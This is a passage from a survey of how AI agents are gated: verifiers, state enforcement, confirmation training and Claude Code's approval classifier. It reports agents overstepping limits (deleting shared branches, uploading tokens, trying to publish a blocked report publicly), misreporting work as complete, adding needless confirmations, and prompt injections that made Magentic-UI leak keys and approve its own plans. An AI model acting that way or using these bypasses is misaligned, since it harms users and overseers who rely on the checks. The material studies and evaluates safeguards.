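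Putting the graph in the agent's prompt and removing the verifier was much less effective than using the full system. On 40 shop tasks, pass^4 fell from 58% to 35% with this change, while the full system reached 73%.

The researchers also checked whether successful agents had followed the procedure. Two of them independently wrote rules for the telephone tasks, covering identification, consent, the order of repairs and the final check, and then agreed on one version. Out of 160 runs, the agent with only a prompt reached the right result in 79 but followed every step in only 28 of those. PolicyGuard reached the right result in 88 and followed every step in 21. PolicyGuide reached the right result in 142 and followed every step in 90, so 52 of its successful runs still broke the procedure.

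In a separate test, simulated airline customers tried to get forbidden changes by lying about their eligibility. They succeeded in about 16 of 80 attempts with the prompt alone, 10 with PolicyGuard and 7 with PolicyGuide. The difference between 7 and 10 is small enough that it is only weak evidence that PolicyGuide works better than PolicyGuard.

The verifier cost between $0.34 and $0.56 per task. That is around 1% of a $40 refund, so a shop may mind the added delay more than the cost. Conversations took about five and a half times as long, and the average airline task went from 36 seconds to about three and a half minutes.

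PolicyGuide's gate blocks only the first unauthorized change after each customer message, then switches off until the next message so that the agent can correct itself. In a stress test, the researchers made the agent repeat a blocked call ten times in each of 13 situations, and all 130 repeats went through. The agent can also proceed if the verifier crashes. Kang and colleagues say that PolicyGuide should not be the only control on high-stakes actions.

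Their theorem shows that even a perfect verifier can guarantee a valid workflow only if it runs before every action that could be the first to break it. A verifier that checks only database changes runs too late if the agent has already told a customer to reset a phone without first diagnosing the fault. PolicyGuide checks more often, but not before every action.

### How a workflow ends

Every request also needs a defined end, or the agent may keep working on one that the customer or company considers closed. *Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025) describes an agent that follows written procedures for sellers on the online marketplace Flipkart. Each procedure is indented text, and its branches end with the instruction "terminate the flow".

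The flows end in different ways. If a seller's account is on hold, the seller gets a message that an email change is not possible, and the flow terminates. A seller with an active account reaches the end only after changing the address. If a blocked product listing can be reactivated, the agent creates a ticket and terminates, though the seller's problem may remain unsolved. The paper does not describe a lock that would stop a later message from restarting a terminated flow. A shop would have to add one to get the protection that a terminal state provides in A2A.

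The email procedure pauses twice, and each time the seller must enter a one-time code to continue. The first code goes to the old address, or to a phone if the seller has lost access to that address, and the second goes to the new address. A code is better evidence than a typed "yes" because it shows that the person controls the account. But the procedure has no branch for a wrong code. The model that chooses the next step has only a general instruction to repeat a sensible earlier step when something fails. To prevent an endless loop, the software ends the flow if an action repeats more than twice.

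Kulkarni tested this on 220 artificial conversations containing 1,221 steps. GPT-4o mini chose the right next step 97.8% of the time, while the older GPT-3.5 did so 56.5% of the time. GPT-4o mini's error rate of about one step in 45 may be acceptable when the agent is explaining why a listing is blocked. But an error that lets someone change an account's email address without the right code isn't acceptable, so ordinary software should enforce that step.

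### Showing, telling or enforcing

PolicyGuide saves a record of each request, but a company still has to decide how to use such a record. It could show the record to the agent, tell the agent what follows from it, or use it to block actions. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, September 2026) compares these options.

The agent in their main test manages a purchasing project. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, mentions finished steps again and orders one step to be redone. The agent succeeds only if it carries out every step it should, exactly once unless the user orders a repeat, and does nothing else. The researchers tried four arrangements:

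- **Conversation only.** The agent has to work out from the conversation which steps remain.
- **Checklist.** The agent sees an accurate, up-to-date list of what is done, blocked or cancelled.
- **Directive.** Software finds the step that the user means and tells the agent what to do, such as not repeating it because it is done.
- **Enforcement.** The software gives the same instruction and also refuses any action that conflicts with the record.

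The table shows the share of ten-step projects that succeeded with two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B.

| Arrangement | Smaller model | Larger model | Larger model, reasoning before each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Directive | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The checklist often failed to prevent mistakes even when it was correct. In one case, the user mentioned a finished step again with a new work-order number but did not ask for it to be repeated. The larger model noted that the checklist marked the step as done, but repeated it. In a shop, the same mistake could lead to a customer being refunded twice.

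When agents reasoned before each reply, much of the difference disappeared, and the gap between directives and enforcement was not statistically significant. Without reasoning, that gap still mostly disappeared for the larger model under a second scoring method, which did not count a reference code as an action when the agent quoted it in a refusal. Enforcement is most clearly worthwhile for models that often ignore instructions.

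Enforcement also had costs:

- **Silent refusals.** The software refused 86 actions by the smaller model, and in 70 of these cases the agent's reply read as if the work were complete. Telling the agent about the refusal in the same turn eliminated the problem.
- **Wrongly blocked work.** With the larger model, about half of the steps missing under enforcement were ones that the software had wrongly marked as blocked. The design has no override rule, so nobody could lift the block.
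- **Misread requests.** When another model reworded the user's requests, the software still identified the right step almost 98% of the time. But success fell from 100% to 78% with enforcement and from 92% to 58% with directives, because a single misread request can spoil a project.
- **Permitted steps that nobody requested.** When the user asked for a blocked step, the smaller model sometimes carried out the missing earlier steps by itself and then the blocked one. The software allowed each action because the record permitted it. A stricter version that also required the user to have asked for the step raised success from 88% to 96%.

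The last problem applies to customer confirmation. A gate that checks only whether a refund is allowed as the next step would let the agent issue one the customer never requested.

Zhang and colleagues also tried enforcement on the airline tasks from τ²-bench. The larger model's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, and the share of conversations with a wrong change to the database fell from 54% to 35%. None of the remaining wrong changes broke a rule that the gate checked. The smaller model rarely attempted actions that broke those rules, so enforcement made no difference to its results. In another benchmark, the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when a task was due. There, enforcement lowered the smaller model's success rate from 63% to 55%, while only showing it the record raised the rate to 72%. So a shop could reasonably enforce "one refund per order", but should be more careful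 about enforcing a model's guess at what the customer meant.

### Checking a stage before leaving it

A record can also be wrong because the agent reports work it hasn't done. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) prevents the agent from marking its own stages complete. A program called the orchestrator keeps the official record, which the agent cannot edit, and gives the agent only the instructions and tools for the current stage. At certain points between stages, a validator looks for evidence on disk, such as a minimum number of analysed files. If items are missing, the agent gets a list of them and repeats the stage. After a set number of failures, the whole task stops.

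Huang and colleagues tested StateGate on a security audit with one hidden flaw that let users bypass a login. Only StateGate found the flaw. An agent with a single long prompt finished in 34.7 minutes but examined only six program files. A workflow with gates that relied on the agent's own reports produced 25,232 readable files, of which the agent analysed 19. StateGate produced 178, analysed all of them and took 66.5 minutes. The test covered a single task, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

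The paper also argues that external checks remain reliable however long the conversation gets. If each of m checks fails with probability δ, the chance that all of them work correctly is (1 − δ)^m, regardless of the conversation's length. With a 1% failure rate and 20 checks, that is about 82%. The checks can't judge the quality of the work, so a careless analysis could pass if the required files exist.

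StateGate's test did not involve a customer, but a shop could use the same design to keep an agent out of the payment stage until the validator finds a record that the customer agreed to the exact refund. The chat software, not the agent, would have to write that record.

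## Deciding when to ask: Magentic-UI and ChatGPT agent

A shop can put an approval gate on its refund tool because the tool does only one thing. A web agent works through a browser, using a few general actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling. One click might enlarge a photo and the next might place an order, so a rule that treats all clicks alike will either require approval for every click or let the order through without it. Two systems from 2025 handle this differently. In Magentic-UI, Microsoft put a separate check between the agent and the browser, while OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent itself to recognise when it should ask.

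### Magentic-UI's action guard

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research. A lead agent called the orchestrator makes a plan and gives the steps to other agents, which browse the web, write code or handle files. An "action guard" checks each proposed action before any of them carries it out.

Developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The guard asks the user to approve or deny any action labeled "always", while actions labeled "never" run at once. For actions labeled "maybe", a second language model, the judge, decides whether the user needs to see them.

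Suppose the customer with the broken lamp uses Magentic-UI to file a claim on the shop's website.

| Action | Label | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll down the order page | Never | The action runs at once |
| Click "Show photo" | Maybe | The judge should let it run |
| Upload a photo of the lamp | Always | The guard asks the customer |
| Click "Submit claim" | Maybe | The judge should send it to the customer |

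The scroll adds no delay because no second model has to check it. The upload needs approval even if the customer asked for that exact photo, because the file may be impossible to retrieve from someone else's server. The two clicks have the same label, so only the judge can distinguish them.

The judge receives a description of the proposed action and the history of the task. Its prompt requires approval for any action that could affect anyone's safety or security, be hard to undo, affect data or privacy, or have an impact on other people. In the prompt's examples, submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase need approval, but an ordinary web search does not. If the judge is unsure, it should require approval.

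Mozannar and colleagues do not report how often the judge gets this right, and their main performance tests don't show it because they switched the guard off. The history may also contain text from websites the agent has visited, so a malicious page could mislead the judge. AWS warns of this danger in its advice on approval tiers. The fixed labels don't have this weakness, but if a developer wrongly labels an action "never", the judge won't check it.

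Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* explains that users can also set the guard to ask before every action, even a button click. That would make the judge's mistakes irrelevant but quickly lead to approval fatigue. A list of allowed websites is less tiring. The agent needs approval to visit any other site, and the request shows the exact address, the page title and the reason for the visit. The exact address helps users spot a fake site, which can copy everything else.

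### Approving the plan before work starts

Magentic-UI also asks the user to approve the whole plan. If the request is unclear, the orchestrator first asks a clarifying question. It then writes the plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, each with a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can edit, add, remove or reorder steps, and no step runs until the user accepts the plan. If the orchestrator later finds that the plan won't work, for example because a website is down, it needs approval for a new one.

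This can catch mistakes that checking each action separately would miss. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The user may know that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger, and so can correct a reasonable-looking plan to search Amazon. Without that correction, every search and click on Amazon would be harmless, and the user might not notice the problem until the agent was ready to pay.

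Approving a plan can't replace approving the payment, though, because the plan is too brief. On three of the four benchmarks in the paper, the median plan had two steps, and each step can contain many clicks. Mozannar and colleagues often found agents doing more in a step than its description implied. An agent can also work around an error within a step without going back to the orchestrator, so what it does may be rather different from what the user approved.

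The orchestrator is also instructed to ask for help when a task needs clarifying, or when the other agents have tried and are stuck. The researchers tested this on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, using a language model to play the user. The agents answered 30.3% of the questions correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each question, although they asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Well-timed questions account for only part of the improvement, because the simulated user also commented on the plans and supplied the final answer itself in the 18% of tasks where the agents had none.

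### Twenty-four attacks

The researchers wrote 24 scenarios to test Magentic-UI's safety. In four, they directly told the agent to do something risky, such as reading a private key, a file that works like a password. In seven, they used fake pages and pop-ups. In twelve, they used prompt injection, hiding instructions for the agent in a file or web page. In the last, they told the agent to open its own control page and approve its own plans. None of the attacks succeeded with the default settings.

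According to the paper, the agent stopped to ask the user in 18 of the 24 scenarios. In 15 of those 18, it had written a new plan and was waiting for approval. Most of the stops therefore came from the rule about plans, so the test provides little evidence about the labels or the judge. In three other scenarios the agent ignored the hidden instructions, in one it left the fake site, and in one the software blocked the page.

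In the remaining scenario, the user told the agent to print the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords. The agent printed them without asking. The only reason no passwords leaked is that the agent was working in a sandbox that didn't contain any. The paper nevertheless concludes that the safeguards ensured the agent consulted users before attempting risky actions.

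The researchers also tested a version with the safeguards turned off, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The fake pages still failed to trick the agent, but prompt injection worked. By varying the hidden text, they got the agent to leak private keys, create a new access key for a GitHub account and search a user's email for login codes. They also got it to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions, which the default version prevents by blocking the interface's address.

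### Twelve users

Twelve people tried Magentic-UI for an hour each. All were fairly familiar with AI agents, but none had used this one. They ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Magentic-UI scored an average of 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five of the twelve said they would like to use it frequently.

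Six participants thought the agent shouldn't have asked before adding an item to a shopping cart, which is easy to undo. Participants wanted it to ask before paying, sending an email or subscribing to something. Three were annoyed that they had to approve the new plan after requesting a change. Four wanted a third option besides "approve" and "deny". Yet five wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was vague, such as their budget for a restaurant. They seem to have valued questions that improved the result more than requests to confirm what they had already decided.

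One participant noticed that the agent wasn't getting prices from the aquarium's official website, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The same person felt confident leaving several tasks running because the system seemed to have a lot of safeguards. This shows that safeguards can make users pay less attention, even when the safeguards depend on that attention. The study included only twelve people for one hour each, so it can't show how common this is or whether users become less careful over time.

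### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released a web agent called Operator in January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the agent's tests and safeguards, describes how it performed before OpenAI added protections. On 100 typical tasks, the agent made 13 mistakes. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe:

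- It sent an email to the wrong person.
- In two tasks, it removed labels from a large number of emails.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service.

OpenAI trained Operator to ask before completing any action that changes something in the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. For example, when a user wants to delete all the emails with a certain label, Operator selects them and then asks whether to proceed, so the user can see what it is about to delete. On a test of 607 tasks in 20 categories, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, a measure called confirmation recall.

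OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but does not explain how it calculated this. If the agent asks 92% of the time, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they see to reduce harmful mistakes by 90%, which is a lot to expect of people confirming routine purchases and emails.

ChatGPT agent, which followed in July 2025, combined Operator's browser with a research tool and a command line. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the agent's confirmation recall as 91.0%, compared with 90.8% and 92.1% for two versions of Operator. OpenAI says 91.0% is an underestimate because many of the recorded failures are "false negatives", which probably means that the agent did ask but the test failed to count it. It does not give a corrected figure.

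Recall was much higher for three critical kinds of action. The agent asked before 100.0% of payments, 99.9% of high-stakes messages and 100.0% of changes to permissions, such as who can open a shared document.

With trained confirmation, the same model chooses each click and decides whether it needs approval. If it mistakes a button that places an order for a link to the next page, it will place the order without asking. Magentic-UI's judge could also misread the button, but it provides a separate check before the click.

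### What 91% recall means

An agent with 91% recall fails to ask for confirmation on 9% of the actions that need it. If the misses are independent, the chance that it asks every time in n such actions is 0.91ⁿ. For 20 actions, this is about 15%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 85%. The table shows how the chance of a miss changes with recall.

| Recall | Chance of at least one miss in 20 actions | Average misses in 1,000 actions |
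|---|---|---|
| 91% | 85% | 90 |
| 95% | 64% | 50 |
| 98% | 33% | 20 |
| 99.9% | 2% | 1 |

Since 91.0% is an underestimate, the second row may be closer to the truth for ChatGPT agent. The misses are also unlikely to be fully independent. A model that cancels a calendar event without asking for confirmation may do so every time. Some users would then see many misses and others none. The average number of misses per user would stay the same, but the chance of a given user seeing at least one would be lower than in the table.

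Failing to ask does harm only if the action is also wrong. Operator made five serious mistakes in 100 tasks before it had safeguards. As a rough illustration, if an agent made mistakes at that rate and failed to ask before 9% of them, about one task in 220 would include a serious mistake that the user had no chance to stop. The true rate could be higher, because whatever confuses the agent about an action may also keep it from asking.

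The critical categories matter more because mistakes in them do more harm. Suppose a wrong calendar entry costs the user $1 worth of time and a wrong payment costs $1,000. An agent with 91% recall would let through 90 of every 1,000 mistaken calendar entries without asking, at a cost of $90. An agent with 99.9% recall would let through only one of every 1,000 mistaken payments, but that one would cost $1,000. An average that counts both kinds of action equally would hide this difference, so the separate figures for payments and permissions are more informative than the 91.0%.

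Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty, and OpenAI does not report how many payments it tested. If it tested 300 and the agent asked for confirmation every time, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 20 payments went unconfirmed would be about 18%.

### Watch mode and refusals

Watch mode pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, and lets it continue when the user returns. It doesn't depend on the model recognising a risky action. Operator used it on certain websites, such as email services. In ChatGPT agent, it started when the agent used the browser in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task.

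Watch mode can detect when a user has gone away, but not when a user who is still there has stopped paying attention. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, tasks usually take 5 to 30 minutes, which is just within the half hour that Bainbridge thought a motivated person could keep watch over an uneventful display. But many people use an agent so they can do something else. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

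OpenAI also trained its agents to refuse some tasks even if the user would have approved them. Operator was supposed to refuse banking transactions, stock trades and high-stakes decisions, and it refused 94% of the high-risk tasks in a test. ChatGPT agent refused 97.0% of prohibited financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89.0% of high-stakes ones such as transfers between accounts. The two versions of Operator had refused 92% and 98% of those high-stakes tasks.

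These refusals are meant to work like a hard deny, but they come from training. In the test, the agent failed to refuse about one in nine of the high-stakes financial tasks. It may have asked for confirmation before completing some of them, but OpenAI does not report how many. OpenAI also blocks some websites at the system level, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

### Confirmation in the 2026 models

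Confirmation recall changed little over the following year. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares several models on the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's leading model at the time.

| Model | Payments | High-stakes messages | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |

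The general figure is close to Operator's 92%, though OpenAI may have changed the test since. The fall from 100% to 98% for payments could be due to chance, since OpenAI does not give the number of cases. If the fall is real, a user who made 20 payments would have about a one in three chance of at least one going through unconfirmed.

OpenAI now trains its models to follow a written confirmation policy in the instructions they receive, along with OpenAI's own rules for high-risk actions. OpenAI can therefore update the policy without retraining the model, and a shop that builds an agent on the model can add its own $100 limit. That limit would still be an instruction to the model, not a check in code.

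For its next leading model, OpenAI measured the outcomes of the agent's actions as well as whether it asked for confirmation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. OpenAI designed the tasks to make mistakes likely, but each could be completed safely. The table shows how often something went wrong with and without the confirmation policy.

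| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. Astra made far fewer mistakes even without it, so the policy had less to prevent, and it made no real difference to Astra's data leaks. Sol had asked before 98% of payments in the July test, but in this test its rate of unauthorised transactions was still 7.4% with the policy. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but high recall on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee safe behaviour on harder ones.

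OpenAI reports recall without a matching rate of unnecessary questions, so we can't tell from its figures whether a model is good at deciding when to ask or just asks a lot. OpenAI does check for unnecessary questions elsewhere. Its tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking for deceptive behaviour included "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which it had previously found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI also warns developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on.

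### ChatGPT agent in use

In June 2026, Operator's own website had closed, and ChatGPT agent still asked users to confirm high-impact actions and used watch mode on certain sites. If a task requires a login, the agent pauses, asks the user to take control of the browser, and takes no screenshots while the user types the password. OpenAI includes the agent's conversations in an employer's compliance logs but leaves out its individual actions, so the employer can't use these logs to count how often the agent acted without asking.

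AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of AI agents, records that the agent needs the user's input for some actions, such as checking out a shopping cart, and that the user can stop it at any time. If the user doesn't respond to a request for feedback, the agent can sometimes proceed anyway. This is sensible for a minor preference, such as the colour of a lamp, but if the question was whether to pay, the agent would be spending money without approval. The index does not specify which kinds of question the agent can skip.

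### Agents that work unattended

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents based on GPT-6 Astra that run continuously on their own cloud computers and contact the user by text message, email or chat. Dots are meant to keep working while the user is away, so pausing whenever the user looked away would be impractical. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots and gave it higher priority among the model's instructions. In early tests, outside experts and OpenAI staff found weaknesses in how dots asked for confirmation and handled sensitive information. OpenAI reports that changes to the policy fixed these problems in the scenarios it tested, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

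An agent that runs for weeks also has to recognise when an earlier permission no longer applies. In one test, OpenAI changed the permissions or the scope of a task while a dot was working on it. The dot responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly.

Dots had more trouble with implicit limits. In another test, each dot worked through a series of related tasks, and what it was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so. The dot moderately overstepped its limits in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. For example, it might edit a shared document or carry information from one task into an unrelated one. None of these cases was severe, but they suggest that a standing approval becomes riskier the longer an agent keeps working.

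OpenAI also adapted a system called Auto-review for dots. A second model checks certain commands and can block them, so OpenAI now combines trained confirmation with a separate judge, as in Magentic-UI. To test the judge, OpenAI edited records of its employees' dots so that an action was no longer allowed, with 30 examples in each of six categories. The judge generally did well but was slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action.

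## Replacing human approval with a classifier: Claude Code

OpenAI first built Auto-review for Codex, its programming agent. Anthropic had added a similar reviewer to Claude Code a month earlier, in March 2026, and by November a model approved actions by default on every Claude Code plan. Anthropic justified the change with measurements of how well people and the model review actions.

### From asking people to asking a model

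Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file change and every command. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, calls this default safe but says it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the requests. Users tired of clicking could set up a sandbox, which takes work to maintain, or turn off the prompts with the "--dangerously-skip-permissions" option.

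Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents tried to help but did more than the user wanted, which it calls overeager behaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

In auto mode, a language model acts as a classifier, sorting each risky action into "allow" or "block". Auto mode began as a trial for one type of business account. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default on every plan by 12 November.

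Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six modes in all:

| Mode | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before most file edits, commands and network requests |
| Accept edits | Edits files in the project without asking, but asks about most other commands |
| Plan | Researches and writes a plan, and normally changes no files until the user approves it |
| Auto | Has the classifier review risky actions |
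| Don't ask | Refuses anything that would need approval |
| Bypass permissions | Runs almost everything at once |

### How the classifier decides

The March design sorts tool calls into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run at once. So do actions that the user's own rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because programmers can review and undo them with version control, software that keeps a history of every file.
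3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

Some users had written very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program. Since a Python program can do nearly anything, auto mode suspends these rules so that the classifier can check the commands.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block the action if in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If the first stage blocks an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. Only these few actions go through the slower, more expensive reasoning.

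The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, because one such as "the user implicitly approved it earlier" could lead the classifier to allow something dangerous. It also removes the results of tool calls, where an attacker could have hidden instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier became worse at recognising overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

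Without the results, the classifier can't always tell whether an action is what the user asked for. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks through a list of jobs on a shared computer and cancels number 123. The classifier hasn't received the list, so it can't tell whose job that is. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so it should block the cancellation even if the job is the user's.

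More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as overwriting shared history, turning off logging or using a password the agent happened to find. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in. A company can configure it to trust other systems.

When an agent delegates work to a helper, the helper receives the agent's instructions in place of a user's message, so whatever the agent asked for looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the helper starts, as well as the helper's actions and its final report.

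### When the classifier blocks an action

The agent normally keeps working after the classifier blocks an action. It receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without trying to get around the block. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

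After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, so 20 wrong blocks would take about 5,000 harmless calls on average. A session that reaches 20 blocks much sooner probably involves a misbehaving agent or a company system that the classifier has no information about.

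In March, Claude Code ended the process if it reached either limit with no person present. By November, it still prevented blocked actions from running but let the agent continue working. This keeps a few wrong blocks from ending an overnight run, but it also gives an overeager agent more attempts. With a 17% miss rate, the chance of at least one dangerous action getting through would be 43% in three independent attempts and 98% in 20. The true figures should be lower, because a classifier that has blocked a command once will probably block a similar one.

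By August, Anthropic had also added hard denies to auto mode. They block the agent from sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and companies can add their own. To take a blocked action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A deny rule in the settings is stricter because it applies in every mode.

Users can lift most other blocks by giving specific permission in the conversation. To allow a force-push, which overwrites shared history, the message must name the branch, so "You can force-push" is not enough. The permission covers one action unless the user says it also applies to later ones.

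Some deletions go to a person instead of the classifier. If the agent tries to delete the user's entire home folder from a terminal, Claude Code shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody responds. After three unanswered prompts, it stops showing the prompt and refuses such commands immediately until the user sends a new message.

### The first tests

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the launch.

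| Test set | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 8.5% of harmless calls | Blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

The first row gives the false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocked. The other two rows give the false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that it allowed. The second stage prevented about 810 unnecessary blocks in 10,000 calls, but it allowed some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

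Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It is about nine of the 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

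Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a big improvement for people who had been skipping all prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. Whether it was an improvement overall depended on how many people reviewed actions that carefully.

### How people did at the same job

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

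Most requests are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's reviewer model approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Many users who reject a plan may just want changes rather than see a danger, since the option in Claude Code is labeled "No, keep planning". Even so, the difference in approval rates suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single command.

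Many users had also weakened the approval gate themselves. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule to allow some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Without a classifier, those sessions would have had no approval step.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The researchers also gave the same commands to auto mode.

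The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
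| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the classifier to approve each command would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone would have blocked, and it would have meant asking someone about every command.

People also blocked only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If human mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, people would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognize as harmful.

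The experiment also measured approval fatigue. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue was only part of the problem, though. Showing people fewer prompts might have kept their rate at about 17%, which is still far below 89%. Anthropic doesn't report why people approved so many dangerous commands. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands, or didn't much care what happened in a test environment.

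### How far the comparison goes

Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. A research vendor hired the testers and recorded their answers, but the published account doesn't list the commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would also like more independent confirmation of the good results Anthropic reports from outside adversarial tests.

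The testers weren't working on their own code. A programmer whose company depends on a database has more reason to read a command that would delete it, and is more likely to recognise the database's name. The 13.6% may therefore be too low for people doing their own work. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which probably made them easier for the classifier than the mistakes agents really make. Whether an overeager action is harmful often depends on the situation and on what the user wanted, and the experiment is weaker evidence of how people and the classifier compare in such cases. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the people and the classifier each blocked in the experiment.

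Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how harmful the actions in each session were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

However, the comparison included only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. Suppose people used both modes equally often, and the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode would be slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions the system flagged or what share of all sessions they made up. Users also chose their own mode, so people in manual mode may have been doing riskier work.

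The experiment is good evidence that people who approve commands all day miss most of the dangerous ones, but weaker evidence that a programmer who gets one request a week, about a system they know well, would do the same.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies more on a sandbox. Inside it, the agent can edit project files and run ordinary commands without approval, but it has to ask before it uses the internet or changes files elsewhere. When Auto-review is on, a separate agent answers these requests in the user's place.

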